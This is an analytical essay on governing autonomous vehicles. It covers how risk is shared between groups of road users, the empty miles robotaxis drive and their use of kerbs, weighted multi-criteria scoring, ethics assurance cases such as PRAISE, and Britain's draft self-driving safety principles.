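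The risk formulas are probably most useful here for testing. The standard planner in the Munich simulations ignored risk, but the researchers could measure how much risk it imposed on each group. A regulator could do the same with an end-to-end system by running it through many scenarios and comparing the risks to occupants, cyclists and pedestrians. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) takes a related approach, evaluating paths by how well they fit human reasons. The tester would need a prediction model independent of the manufacturer's, because if both models had the same error in predicting how people cross a road, an unsafe car could pass the test.

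## Choosing values for a whole transport system

A planner that divides risk fairly still accounts only for the people around one car. A whole fleet also adds traffic, takes up kerb space, competes with taxi drivers and gives some people journeys they could not make before, and crash records show none of these effects. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Waymo's collision rate per mile in California was its lowest in seven quarters. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company's cars also drove 18 per cent further than in the previous quarter while providing 3 per cent fewer rides.

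### Empty cars, kerbs and jobs

Taxis have always covered some distance without a passenger, which the trade calls deadheading. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026), Abdelhalim calculated Waymo's deadheading from the company's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Between August 2023 and December 2025, the cars drove about 139 million km (86 million miles), 54 per cent of it with a passenger. The share of distance with a passenger began at 36 per cent and stabilised at 55 to 57 per cent from mid-2025, but had fallen to 52 per cent by the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that cars were moving into new areas, but the data are not enough to establish the cause. Zoox, a much smaller rival, drove 56.7 per cent of its distance empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's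 *Operating activity*.

The transport writer David Zipper told Streetsblog California (2026) that industry insiders had assured him deadheading would become very low. So far robotaxis drive empty about as much as human ride-hail drivers do, or somewhat more. Young, Allen and Wang (2026) estimate in *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* that roughly a third of ride-hail travel in Toronto is empty, and Abdelhalim cites an American estimate of over 40 per cent. A robotaxi that replaces an Uber therefore changes traffic only a little. One that replaces a private car usually adds an empty trip, and one that replaces a bus seat adds nearly its whole journey to traffic.

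It is hard to establish how much congestion this causes. Waymo redacts the number of trips in each neighbourhood, so outsiders can't tell whether an empty car was on a busy street at rush hour or a quiet one at midnight. Driverless taxis also still made up only a fraction of California's taxi trips in late 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. There are only forecasts for the longer term. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a review of 195 estimates that predicted, on average, 5.95 per cent more driving in American cities. Some of this extra driving would be a benefit, because it would carry people who cannot drive.

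Cities could reduce empty driving by giving the cars somewhere to wait. *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a simulation of 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. The robotaxis drove 564,650 km a day when they could not wait at the kerb, and less when they could. But other people need the kerb too, and Kucera (*Op-Ed*, 2026) objects to giving one of the world's most valuable companies free use of space that residents pay for.

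Evidence on jobs and access is thinner. Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo has lowered their pay, but a union's statement isn't enough to separate Waymo's effect from other causes. Under the rules in CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, operators must report how many wheelchair-accessible rides people request and how many they get, but those counts leave out people who have stopped requesting them.

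These concerns all arose when Waymo asked to expand across California. Three organisations for blind people were among 29 supporters. San Diego's transit agency protested. After a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, it feared that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand. The agency also wanted local governments to have a say, and its taxicab committee warned of lost jobs. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved the expansion that August. They ruled that the protests concerned broader policy or road safety, which another agency oversees, while their own task was to check whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements.

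### Scoring policies against many criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a method for comparing policies that each do well on different things. Participants agree on a list of criteria, score every policy on each one, decide how much each criterion matters, and add up the results. The value of policy a is

V(a) = w₁·s₁(a) + w₂·s₂(a) + … + wₙ·sₙ(a)

where each s is a score and each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers had already used the method to rank the harms of drugs. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, applied it to autonomous vehicles.

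The panel had 19 researchers from fields including ethics, computer science, transport engineering and public policy. The lead author drafted a list of criteria from the literature, and a smaller group revised it. The full panel then tested it in a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see the group's results and answer again. After a workshop in February 2020, the list had 13 harms, such as road deaths, lost driving jobs and streets that are harder to walk in, and eight benefits, such as economic activity and proper oversight.

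The panel compared four scenarios:

1. No autonomous vehicles.
2. Autonomous vehicles without regulation.
3. Regulated vehicles that private individuals may own.
4. Regulated vehicles that only commercial fleets may own.

Members scored the harms and benefits on a four-point scale, discussed the results, and scored them again on a ten-point scale. They also set their own weights. Regulated fleets scored best on both harms and benefits, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership, and the status quo had the greatest harms. The panel expected the largest improvement for people who lose their mobility, such as older people who can no longer hold a licence because of their eyesight. The unregulated scenario matched or outscored the others only on economic activity.

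Dubljevic and colleagues tried the method only on experts' opinions about hypothetical policies. They call their result a prediction, and testing it would require comparing real places that had chosen different policies.

The set-up also favoured the result in some ways. Two of the scenarios were regulated by definition, so they were bound to do well on oversight and accountability, one of the two highest-scoring benefits. The status quo served as the baseline, so the panel did not score its benefits. Pedestrian injuries could count twice, once as a harm and again as a benefit if they decreased. Dubljevic and colleagues themselves call it "problematic" to combine harms and benefits using weights that panel members had set for both together. Regulated fleets would plausibly do less harm than unregulated ones, but the panel's calculations add little support for that conclusion.

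### The same scores with different weights

The dispute over kerbs is a small example. Suppose a city can either let robotaxis wait at any free kerb or make them return to depots between rides. A panel has scored both policies from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) on three things the city cares about. The scores are invented.

| | Kerb waiting | Depots only |
|---|---|---|
| Short waits for passengers | 9 | 5 |
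| Little extra traffic | 7 | 3 |
| Wheelchair users can board at the kerb | 2 | 9 |
| **Total with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3** | **6.3** | **5.6** |
| **Total with weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5** | **5.0** | **6.5** |

The ranking reverses although the scores are the same. Kerb waiting leads by four points on each of the first two criteria and trails by seven on the third. Depots therefore win whenever the third weight is above 4/11, or about 0.36, however the city splits the rest. Sensible people could easily choose weights on either side of that figure. The method can't determine who is right, but it shows that they can stop arguing about traffic forecasts and discuss how much kerb access matters.

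### What a developer's objectives leave out

The panel's criteria were meant for governments. In *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, Gilbert (2021) argues that fleet designers, too, should consider wider effects. Developers mostly measure local interactions, such as how safely and efficiently a car drives among nearby vehicles. They tend to treat everything else as out of scope, even though the software that routes a large fleet will affect where traffic goes and which places are easy to reach.

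Extra trips are a good example. In Gilbert's model, someone takes a trip if

u ≥ t·α + f

where u is what the trip is worth to them, t is the travel time, α is the cost to them of an hour's travel, and f is the fare. Suppose a trip is worth $12, takes half an hour and costs $5. For someone who values an hour at $20, the total cost is $15, so they stay at home. If they can work or sleep in a driverless car, an hour may cost them only $10. The total falls to $10 and they go. The developer records a safe journey and a satisfied customer, but the street has one more car on it.

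In *Sociotechnical Specification for the Broader Impacts of Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary of later work with four colleagues, Gilbert (2022) defines the remedy, "sociotechnical specification", as deliberating about a fleet's design in light of its political and economic context. Designers sort the issues by how settled they are. They can simply implement some features, but they must first justify taking control of others, and some problems don't yet have an agreed definition. For instance, a fleet's direct effect on air quality is fairly easy to measure, but mining cobalt for its batteries raises political and legal questions that routing software can't settle.

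For effects that designers can model, the dissertation proposes proxy measures, which stand in for something harder to measure. The third column lists ways these proxies could mislead, some of which Gilbert also raises.

| Concern | Proxy measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy food | Households for which a good food shop takes little longer to reach than the easiest poor one | A fleet could improve it by making poor shops harder to reach |
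| Pollution | People near the exhaust, each counted as 1 ÷ distance² for every second | It rewards moving traffic on to streets with fewer residents |
| Climate | Carbon dioxide from all the trips that become worth taking | A blind person's first independent journey counts only as a cost |
| Street markets | Average number of shops a pedestrian visits while stopping for passing cars | It ignores noise and stress |
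| Local business | Customers who can reach a shop in the time they are willing to spend | A gain for one district may be a loss for another |

Gilbert also models road wear. If every car takes the smoothest road available, all the roads need repair at about the same time, even though spreading the wear evenly sounds fair.

Gilbert did not test these sketches on a working fleet. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, a related attempt from the same year (2021), used a traffic simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area to judge routing strategies by their effects on a city. Gilbert argues that a crude measure is better than none, because otherwise companies will settle these trade-offs privately or by accident. This is a convincing reason to monitor the effects, but a weaker reason to let software optimise for them, since a fleet that pursues a crude measure could do harm that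 a fleet ignoring it would not. Regulators could start by publishing the measures and only later set targets.

The share of empty driving has similar problems. Waymo's empty distance per trip fell from about 8.2 km in August 2023 to 4.5 km at the end of 2025, which is a real improvement. But a company can also lower its share of empty driving by selling longer rides, without reducing the distance its cars drive empty.

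Gilbert does not want companies to dictate public policy through their routing software. He thinks fleets will probably have to become public utilities or answer to public officials.

### Turning down the lights

Stone and colleagues propose darker roads to promote a value, darkness, that has little to do with driving. Their nine reasons to value darkness include emotional well-being, a connection to nature and the cultural heritage of the night sky. Over 80 per cent of the world's people live under light-polluted skies. Street lamps use about 114 terawatt-hours of electricity a year worldwide, and lamps in the car parks of developed countries used another 88 in 2005.

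Designers can treat darkness as a goal or as a constraint, meaning that new vehicles must not make light pollution worse. Stone and colleagues prefer the goal, which is much more demanding. Vehicles must be able to drive without headlights or street lamps. Authorities need a timetable for switching lamps off, new safety procedures, and a redesign of the places where dark and lit roads meet.

Car parks are the easier of the two cases. If cars park themselves, the owner can turn off the lights one section at a time and keep some lamps for maintenance and emergencies. On a motorway, the lights must stay on as long as even one car has a human driver, so most of the gain there would come only after nearly everyone had paid for an automated vehicle.

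Stone and colleagues chose these places partly because few people walk there, and they did not examine how far reduced lighting might compromise other goals, such as safety. But a city looking for savings would soon consider ordinary streets, where lamps also serve people on foot. Pedestrians need light to notice a broken kerb, to see who is coming towards them, and to be visible to cyclists and human drivers. A car that detects pedestrians with lasers doesn't meet any of these needs. Some people may also walk through a car park to reach a bus stop. Stone and colleagues suggest infrared cameras for security and mention that vandalism reportedly fell on some darkened campuses. However, less vandalism doesn't show that people feel safe walking there, and cameras take away some of their privacy.

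A better requirement for city streets would treat lighting for drivers separately from lighting for pedestrians. The road authority could remove lighting that only helps drivers once no driver needs it, and keep low lamps over footpaths and crossings, perhaps ones that brighten when somebody approaches. It could then measure the light on the footpath, injuries after dark and the number of people walking at night. Counting walkers matters because injuries also fall when people become too frightened to go out. The road authority would be responsible for the lamps, and the vehicle manufacturer would be responsible for detecting people in the dark.

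### Small groups and absent ones

Adding up scores can let many small gains outweigh a serious loss to a few people. Suppose that switching off a district's lamps gives one point to each of 50,000 residents, who get lower bills and a better view of the stars, but takes 100 points from each of 200 people who walk home from night shifts. The gains total 50,000 and the losses 20,000, so the total favours switching the lamps off. The kerb example has the same flaw. With the first set of weights, kerb waiting would still win by 5.7 to 5.6 if its score for wheelchair users fell to zero because they had to board in the traffic lane.

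The usual reply is to set minimum thresholds before adding up the scores, much like the cap on individual risk in the Munich planner. If every policy had to score at least 5 for boarding at the kerb, the city would have to reject unrestricted kerb waiting whatever the weights. But where existing services fall short, a strict threshold could exclude every option, including those that would improve matters. Requiring only that no group end up worse off avoids this problem but preserves today's inequalities. A threshold still seems justified for physical safety. One for something like waiting times is harder to defend, because a large gain to others can justify a small loss to one group.

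A threshold also gives planners a reason to look for other options. The city might charge robotaxis to wait in marked bays, away from places where wheelchair users board. If this policy scored 8, 6 and 7 on the three criteria, it would total 7.1 with the first weights and 7.0 with the second, beating both original policies in each case. It would also partly meet Kucera's objection to free kerb space. Finding such an option may often be more useful than refining the weights.

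The result also depends on who is asked. Most of the 19 experts became co-authors of the study, and Dubljevic and colleagues concede that such groups "do not nearly represent society as a whole". Nearly all of them weighted the criteria similarly, which might mean that the weights are sound or just that academics think alike. The United States has about 1.7 million lorry drivers, who would probably give lost jobs more weight. *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses stakeholders' concerns to advise the experts, reversing the usual arrangement. Even then, broad categories of stakeholder can mislead. A blind passenger may need only a car that drives itself, whereas a wheelchair user may need a ramp and a clear kerb, so one representative for "disabled people" could easily overlook the needs of one group.

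The people who list the options have as much influence as those who set the weights. *Sociomobility of the 21st century* (2021) reviewed 185 articles on the social side of autonomous vehicles and found that they mostly treated the future of mobility as a question about cars. None of the expert panel's four scenarios involved spending the money on buses instead.

Sensitivity tests are a partial answer. An analyst can recalculate the ranking with each group's weights, or with one group left out. If the same policy keeps winning, the make-up of the panel matters little, and if the winner changes, officials at least know which disagreement they have to resolve. But recalculating cannot add a criterion or a policy that nobody proposed, so it also helps to ask more people at the start, for example through public workshops, as Britain has done.

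Officials should also give public reasons for their choice, meaning reasons they can defend to the people who lose by it. "The panel gave jobs a weight of 0.03" only restates the decision. The legal reason given to the San Diego taxi drivers was that their objection belonged in the CPUC's separate rulemaking on autonomous vehicles. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision in that rulemaking, dealt with exemptions, permits, changes to operating conditions and airports. It left the proceeding open but did not cover taxi jobs.

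## An ethics assurance case for a robotaxi service

An assurance case could work better than a table of weighted scores when officials have to justify a robotaxi service to the people it leaves worse off. It is structured like a safety case but can also argue for properties other than safety. Researchers at the University of York have used this structure to argue that a service is ethically acceptable as a whole, with a city-centre robotaxi as their example. A committee of researchers and industry experts had earlier taken the more familiar approach of turning general principles for AI into recommendations for the car industry.

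### From AI principles to duties for carmakers

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. These requirements apply to AI systems in general, including chatbots and cars. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) presents the work of the AI4People-Automotive committee, which adapted them to automated vehicles and made separate recommendations for companies and policymakers.

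On human agency, the committee recommends that someone in the car should always be able to take over, but only up to level 3. At level 4, an override should work only when it doesn't undermine the car's own safety mechanisms, perhaps after a delay, because a sudden intervention can disrupt a manoeuvre already under way. A level 5 car needs no override, partly because it should also serve people who can't drive. For handovers at lower levels, the committee found no agreement on how much time a driver needs, so each company should document why it chose its own figure, and policymakers should set common standards.

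On fairness, the committee cites an American study of crosswalks in which twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians as white ones, and Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer. Software that learns from such driving could reproduce the same bias. Companies should test their systems for differences by skin tone, gender and age, and policymakers should consider having ethics boards test them too. These tests need to cover how the car drives as well as what its cameras detect, because a car could detect every pedestrian equally well and still stop less often for some.

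Accountability calls for records of training data, a log of the vehicle's actions, and regular outside audits. The committee also suggests that each country authorize a body to examine a vehicle's code and data after a fatal crash.

These duties are specific enough to check. But the committee offers them as a checklist, and a company could complete every item while its passengers got nearly all the benefit and pedestrians bore much of the risk. Where rights conflict, Lütge and colleagues leave the choice to legislators but give them no method for making it.

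### How a structured argument works

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry did the same after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, explain that the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets that goal. The rules then don't have to prescribe technical solutions that may soon be out of date. Cherns similarly advised designers to specify only what is essential.

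Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that York researchers developed in the 1990s. The main claim is at the top, the claims that support it branch out below, and references to evidence are at the bottom. A strategy explains how the lower claims support the one above. Context boxes define terms and limits, and assumptions are statements that the writer accepts without evidence. As *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains, a hollow diamond marks a part of the argument that nobody has developed yet.

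Suppose an operator claims that its car gives way to people at crossings in dry weather. It might support this with three lower claims, that the car detects people, predicts that they will cross and brakes in time. The evidence might be track tests. If the tests used only adult-sized dummies, they don't support the claim for children. A reviewer who notices this can use the diagram to trace which higher claims depend on the tests. All such support is provisional, since new evidence can overturn a claim that once seemed sound.

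### Four claims about one robotaxi

*A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Menon and Alexander, 2019) proposed an ethics case for these vehicles, concerned mainly with informed consent and the acceptance of risk. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) has a broader scope. Its argument pattern, PRAISE, is a template that others can fill in for a particular system. Its example is a hypothetical robotaxi that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles (8 km) wide.

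The main claim is that using the robotaxi for this purpose and in this place is ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues define this as meaning that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". This standard comes from social contract philosophy, especially the work of T. M. Scanlon. A deployment can meet it even if some people object. An objection is reasonable if a person could maintain it while honestly looking for terms that everyone else could accept too.

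Four principles from medical ethics supply the claims below it.

| Principle | Claim | What the operator has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | The service benefits identified groups. | The kind, likelihood and importance of each benefit, and a plan to monitor it |
| Non-maleficence | The service causes no unjustified harm. | The kind, likelihood and severity of each hazard, and a plan to monitor it |
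| Respect for autonomy | The service doesn't unduly limit people's control over their own lives. | No undue pressure or deception; informed consent; behaviour that people would endorse; a way to stop the car |
| Justice | The service distributes benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fairly. | No group left with only risk; no deepening of inequality; agreement on the trade-offs |

The groups include passengers, pedestrians, residents, taxi drivers, the workers who build and run the cars, the companies and the city council. Harm includes injury, stress, lost income and intrusion on people's privacy by cameras.

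The autonomy claim covers things that a crash record would not show. For example, a lone passenger at night may not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party, so software that combined rides purely by route could fail this claim. Pedestrians can hardly consent individually, and Porter and colleagues accept that a trustworthy regulator may consent for them. In Tempe, the state and federal authorities had barely examined Uber's tests, so their permission would have been a poor substitute for consent. If the car malfunctions, Porter and colleagues would prefer it to stop safely before it hands control to a passenger or remote operator. Otherwise, that person might be blamed for something they could barely influence.

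For each of the first three claims, the operator draws up a table showing each group's benefits, remaining risks or limits on autonomy. The justice claim relies on all three tables. Transparency supports the whole argument, because nobody can judge these claims without information that is sufficient, true, relevant and clear. This information should explain how the software works and why people made decisions such as which training data to use. Disclosing too many documents can distract readers from the one that matters.

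### From a fair distribution to the evidence

Porter and colleagues leave most of the evidence open because their service is imaginary. Filled in for three groups, the justice branch might look like this:

- Claim: The service distributes its benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy fairly among everyone it affects.
  - Context: "Fairly" takes existing inequalities into account. The service runs only in the area around the station.
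  - Strategy: Compare what each group gains and bears, check the effect on existing inequalities, and then seek agreement.
  - Lower claim: No group bears risk without a real benefit or compensation.
  - Lower claim: The service doesn't deepen existing inequalities.
  - Lower claim: Representatives of every group accept the distribution, after any changes they need.

The claim about risk and benefit then divides by group.

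| Group | Claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Travel becomes easier or cheaper, at a small risk. | Fares and waiting times before and after; passenger injuries per million km; wheelchair-accessible rides requested and provided | Wheelchair users wait much longer than others. |
| Pedestrians | Walking in the area becomes safer. | Injuries and near misses to people on foot, against human drivers on the same streets; tests of whether the car stops equally for everyone | Injuries to pedestrians rise, even if total injuries fall. |
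| Displaced drivers | Drivers who lose work receive meaningful compensation. | Earnings before and after, compared with a similar city; jobs and pay after retraining | Retrained drivers earn far less than before. |

The pedestrian claim is stricter than the EU's test of overall risk. A service that reduced total deaths but put pedestrians at greater risk could pass the EU test but would not meet the pedestrian claim.

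The drivers' claim needs a comparison, which the Atlanta drivers' union lacked when it blamed Waymo for lower pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 drivers earned £600 a week before the service began and £480 afterwards, while earnings in a similar city without robotaxis fell from £600 to £570. The service would then probably account for £90 of each driver's weekly loss, which is £4,680 a year per driver and about £1.9 million for all 400. If the operator paid £1 million into a retraining fund, that would cover roughly half of the first year's loss.

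The evidence for the claim about inequality might be data on fares and bus services in each neighbourhood. Porter and colleagues worry that residents on low incomes may have to go further to find affordable transport once the service arrives.

The last step is to reach agreement. Representatives of the groups and a team of specialists repeatedly compare their judgements about particular effects with ethical principles and with practical facts such as cost and law. They adjust the service until each group can accept it without an unpalatable compromise. Porter and colleagues call this "reflective equilibrium", following the philosopher John Rawls. Their examples of adjustments include safer street design for vulnerable pedestrians, retraining for taxi drivers, and air-quality figures that the council publishes, with a promise to reconsider the service if the air gets worse. The evidence for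 this step would be a record of who took part, what they changed and who still disagreed.

### What an ordinary safety case leaves out

An ordinary safety case mostly concerns physical harm. Waymo's safety case starts from the absence of unreasonable risk, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Such an argument would support part of the non-maleficence claim, but it needn't establish that anyone benefits, that people consented, or that the risks are distributed fairly.

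Habli and colleagues have since combined the two kinds of argument. In their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), the PRAISE claims are at the top, the safety argument for the whole vehicle is below them, and arguments about its AI models are at the bottom. A reviewer could trace a claim about fairness to pedestrians down to the images that trained the pedestrian detector. The same structure can include the general-purpose models that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers.

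*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recognises that different stakeholders may accept different levels of risk, and suggests that one core argument could have a separate view for each stakeholder. In *The Bigger Picture of Safety on Roads*, Monkhouse, Rivett and Blackburn (2025) widen the safety argument from the vehicle to the public road system. The pedestrian claim needs this wider scope because a robotaxi operator can't provide evidence that the city maintains its signals.

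PRAISE includes no claim about responsibility, which Porter and colleagues left to a separate argument because of its legal complexity. This is a serious gap, since a service could distribute its risks fairly while an injured pedestrian still did not know whom to approach. A law that names in advance who is answerable, like those in Britain and Germany, would fill much of this gap.

### Judgements that no evidence can replace

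Economists can estimate what the drivers lost, but nobody can determine from a survey whether repaying half of it is "meaningful" compensation. There is also no common unit for comparing a passenger's saved time, a pedestrian's lower risk and a driver's lost career. Deciding what counts as "undue" in the autonomy claim is similarly difficult, because every traffic rule limits people's choices to some extent.

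Counting objections doesn't show which are reasonable. A driver who loses £4,680 a year without compensation surely has a reasonable objection, but one who would reject any competitor probably doesn't. Judging objections by their reasonableness protects small groups better than adding up scores does. Under PRAISE, the night-shift workers in the street-lighting example could reasonably reject the plan until someone improved it.

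The standard can also favour the status quo, since the main claim concerns only objections to deploying the service. A blind resident might object just as strongly to keeping it out, and no branch of the argument deals with that objection. It would be fairer to compare the strongest objection to each option, including having no robotaxis.

Someone also has to decide whom the argument should include. Porter and colleagues ask whether it should cover miners, the workers who label training images, and future generations. A narrow scope keeps the work manageable, but they warn that it can become "a form of wilful myopia".

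### Favourable evidence and persuasive diagrams

A company that wants approval has an incentive to look for evidence that supports its claims. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) observes that engineers sometimes use Goal Structuring Notation to document decisions they have already made. Habli and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a safety case becomes mere paperwork, a problem that an official review highlighted after the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

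One remedy is to record doubts in the case itself. The BIG argument attaches "confidence arguments" to important points. If a company claims to have identified every hazard, for instance, it must also explain how people compiled, reviewed and updated the list of hazards. Uber relied on the claim that one operator in the car would notice the software's failures. A confidence argument for that claim would have needed evidence that operators were watching the road, which Uber seldom checked. The tables in PRAISE also have room to record uncertainty about each benefit and risk.

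But the company still chooses which doubts to record, so independent challenge is probably more important. Outside reviewers could state before a trial which findings would defeat each claim, and then run their own tests. They would need the operator's data. As long as Waymo redacts the number of trips in each neighbourhood, for example, outsiders can't properly check a claim that its service reaches poorer areas.

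A tidy diagram can also make a weak argument look strong. Suppose a claim in the diagram depends on ten lower claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Each lower claim would need a probability of about 99.5 per cent to raise that to 95 per cent.

Defenders reply that the diagram at least shows readers where to look, whereas readers can overlook a missing step in a long report. They are right about missing steps, but a diagram can't show whether the evidence is good. *LLMs as Judges* explores using language models to review assurance cases automatically. Such reviews could plausibly catch an unsupported claim more easily than a misleading track test.

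There is little evidence that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues report that critics complain of a lack of robust evidence, and concede that industries adopt the method largely because it seems sensible. An ethics case has the same weakness and adds claims that are harder to measure.

### The people who are missing

PRAISE can reproduce its writers' assumptions if the people affected never see a draft. Porter and colleagues intend those people to help complete and test each case, and to change the template if necessary. They also want the most vulnerable groups to be strongly represented, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to stop powerful participants from dominating. This may be difficult for an ethicist paid by the operator.

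The main evidence from actual use of PRAISE comes from a hospital service. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applied PRAISE to Dora, an automated system that telephones patients for routine check-ups, most often after cataract surgery. Twelve NHS trusts had commissioned Dora. Three people from York and three from Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, worked through the argument in four workshops.

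The team found that existing checks had covered risks to patients much more thoroughly than risks to clinicians. If Dora handles the easy cases, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out sooner, and trainees may get less practice. Individual clinicians also have little say in whether their hospital uses Dora, but they might be blamed if it goes wrong, as Rafaela Vasquez was in Tempe. The team suggested offering the option of a human call to patients who need one, providing a contact number, and clarifying the rules on clinicians' responsibility.

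These findings somewhat reduce the worry about favourable evidence, because company staff helped to uncover risks that the company had not fully examined. The result on participation is much weaker, because the workshops did not yet include patients' representatives or a wider group of front-line clinicians. The team found no group that clearly bore an unacceptable combination of risk and benefit, but this assumed that the limits on autonomy were tolerable, which clinicians might well have disputed.

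Porter and colleagues named three early signs that the method works: people can complete a case, it reveals issues that other methods miss, and it leads to practical changes that make the distribution fairer. The Dora workshops came close to showing the first sign and largely showed the second. For the third, Kaas and colleagues describe only changes that they proposed.

The University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page gives Dora as the only example of the method in use, so the robotaxi example remains hypothetical. Newer tools could make such a case easier to write without involving the people it leaves out. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* is free, open-source and available to anyone affected, but *Fair by design* (2024) expects it to interest mainly developers. *E-LENS* (2025) builds an ethics case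 from users' requirements, which would suit passengers better than pedestrians, who did not choose to use a robotaxi.

Participation also has to be able to affect the decision. An ethics case for Waymo's expansion would have included in its main argument the job losses that San Diego's taxi drivers feared. But this would have helped the drivers only if the regulator could refuse or change the service because the argument failed.

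## The British draft safety principles and the UN regulation

In Britain, a minister will be able to refuse a self-driving service, but on narrower grounds than an ethics case would cover. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself on public roads without a person monitoring it. In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles for this decision. In the same month, the UN's vehicle forum voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems. Both texts compare the vehicle with a careful and competent human driver.

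### One test and two outcomes

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if somebody has designed or adapted it to drive itself by means of some feature, and if that feature can do so safely and legally. To help decide what counts as safe, the minister must prepare a statement of safety principles with a view to securing two outcomes:

1. Authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.
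2. Roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than they would be without them.

The vehicles could achieve the first outcome without the second, because the second also depends on how much people travel. If self-driving vehicles replaced all others and injured 20 per cent fewer people per kilometre, but cheap rides increased traffic by 30 per cent, injuries would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Testing a single vehicle could not reveal this increase in advance.

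By law, the minister must have particular regard to the statement when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle, and must assess each year how far the performance of the whole self-driving fleet is consistent with it. Only the annual review could detect the extra injuries in the example, and the reviewers would have to estimate how much people would have driven anyway. In its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government treats authorisation as the main use of the statement. It adds that the regulator of vehicles already in service might consult the principles before investigating an incident or imposing a penalty.

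The company responsible for an authorised vehicle must ensure that the vehicle complies with the principles. Highway authorities have no duties under the statement, although under the government's road safety strategy, roads as well as vehicles should protect people from human error. The strategy aims to reduce deaths and serious injuries by 65 per cent by 2035.

### The ten draft principles

Principles 1 to 5 describe good driving in general. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads. It should stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave in ways that other people can predict. These aims can conflict. Rural drivers whom the government consulted wanted cars to cross road markings where safety required it, and some worried that cars that followed the rules rigidly would frustrate other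 drivers into taking risks. The draft does not rank the aims, so manufacturers and the officials who assess them will have to settle these conflicts.

Under Principle 8, vehicles should detect and follow instructions from the emergency services. Under Principle 9, they should drive themselves only within the limits of their design and have a strategy for when they might exceed those limits. The usual strategy is a minimal risk manoeuvre, but a car that stops where its passengers are safe may still block a fire engine. Assessors should therefore test vehicles against both principles together.

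Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all". They should minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid any "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The German and European tests of overall risk do not cover such an increase. In the earlier example, where total deaths fell but ten more pedestrians and cyclists died, a British regulator could object to the ten extra deaths.

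The word "disproportionate" weakens this protection. In its explanation of the draft, the government says that better safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule out any increase in a group's risk. But the principle allows some increase and doesn't specify what it should be proportionate to. Some people might accept a 25 per cent rise in risk for pedestrians and cyclists because the risk to occupants halved, while others might reply that people outside the car gain nothing from the ride and should bear no extra risk for it. A complete ban on increases would be hard to apply to small groups, because their injury figures vary by chance from year to year. But the government could prohibit any increase that the data show with reasonable confidence.

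Under Principle 7, vehicles should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision. The draft lists pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. Vehicles would therefore treat some people differently because of their age or disability, whereas Germany's Act forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. The two rules are compatible because they apply at different moments. A car that slows down beside a child reduces the danger before it would have to choose between lives. A manufacturer selling in both countries would need software that uses age to drive more gently but ignores it once a collision is unavoidable. This could take some care to build, since a planner may use the same risk estimate for both decisions.

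Principle 10 is the most technical and may be the most important. Vehicles should suit the territory where they will operate, and any human driving data used to judge them should come from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. The government cites Waymo's American crash record as a sign that automated vehicles can outperform average drivers, but under Principle 10 that record could hardly support a British application on its own.

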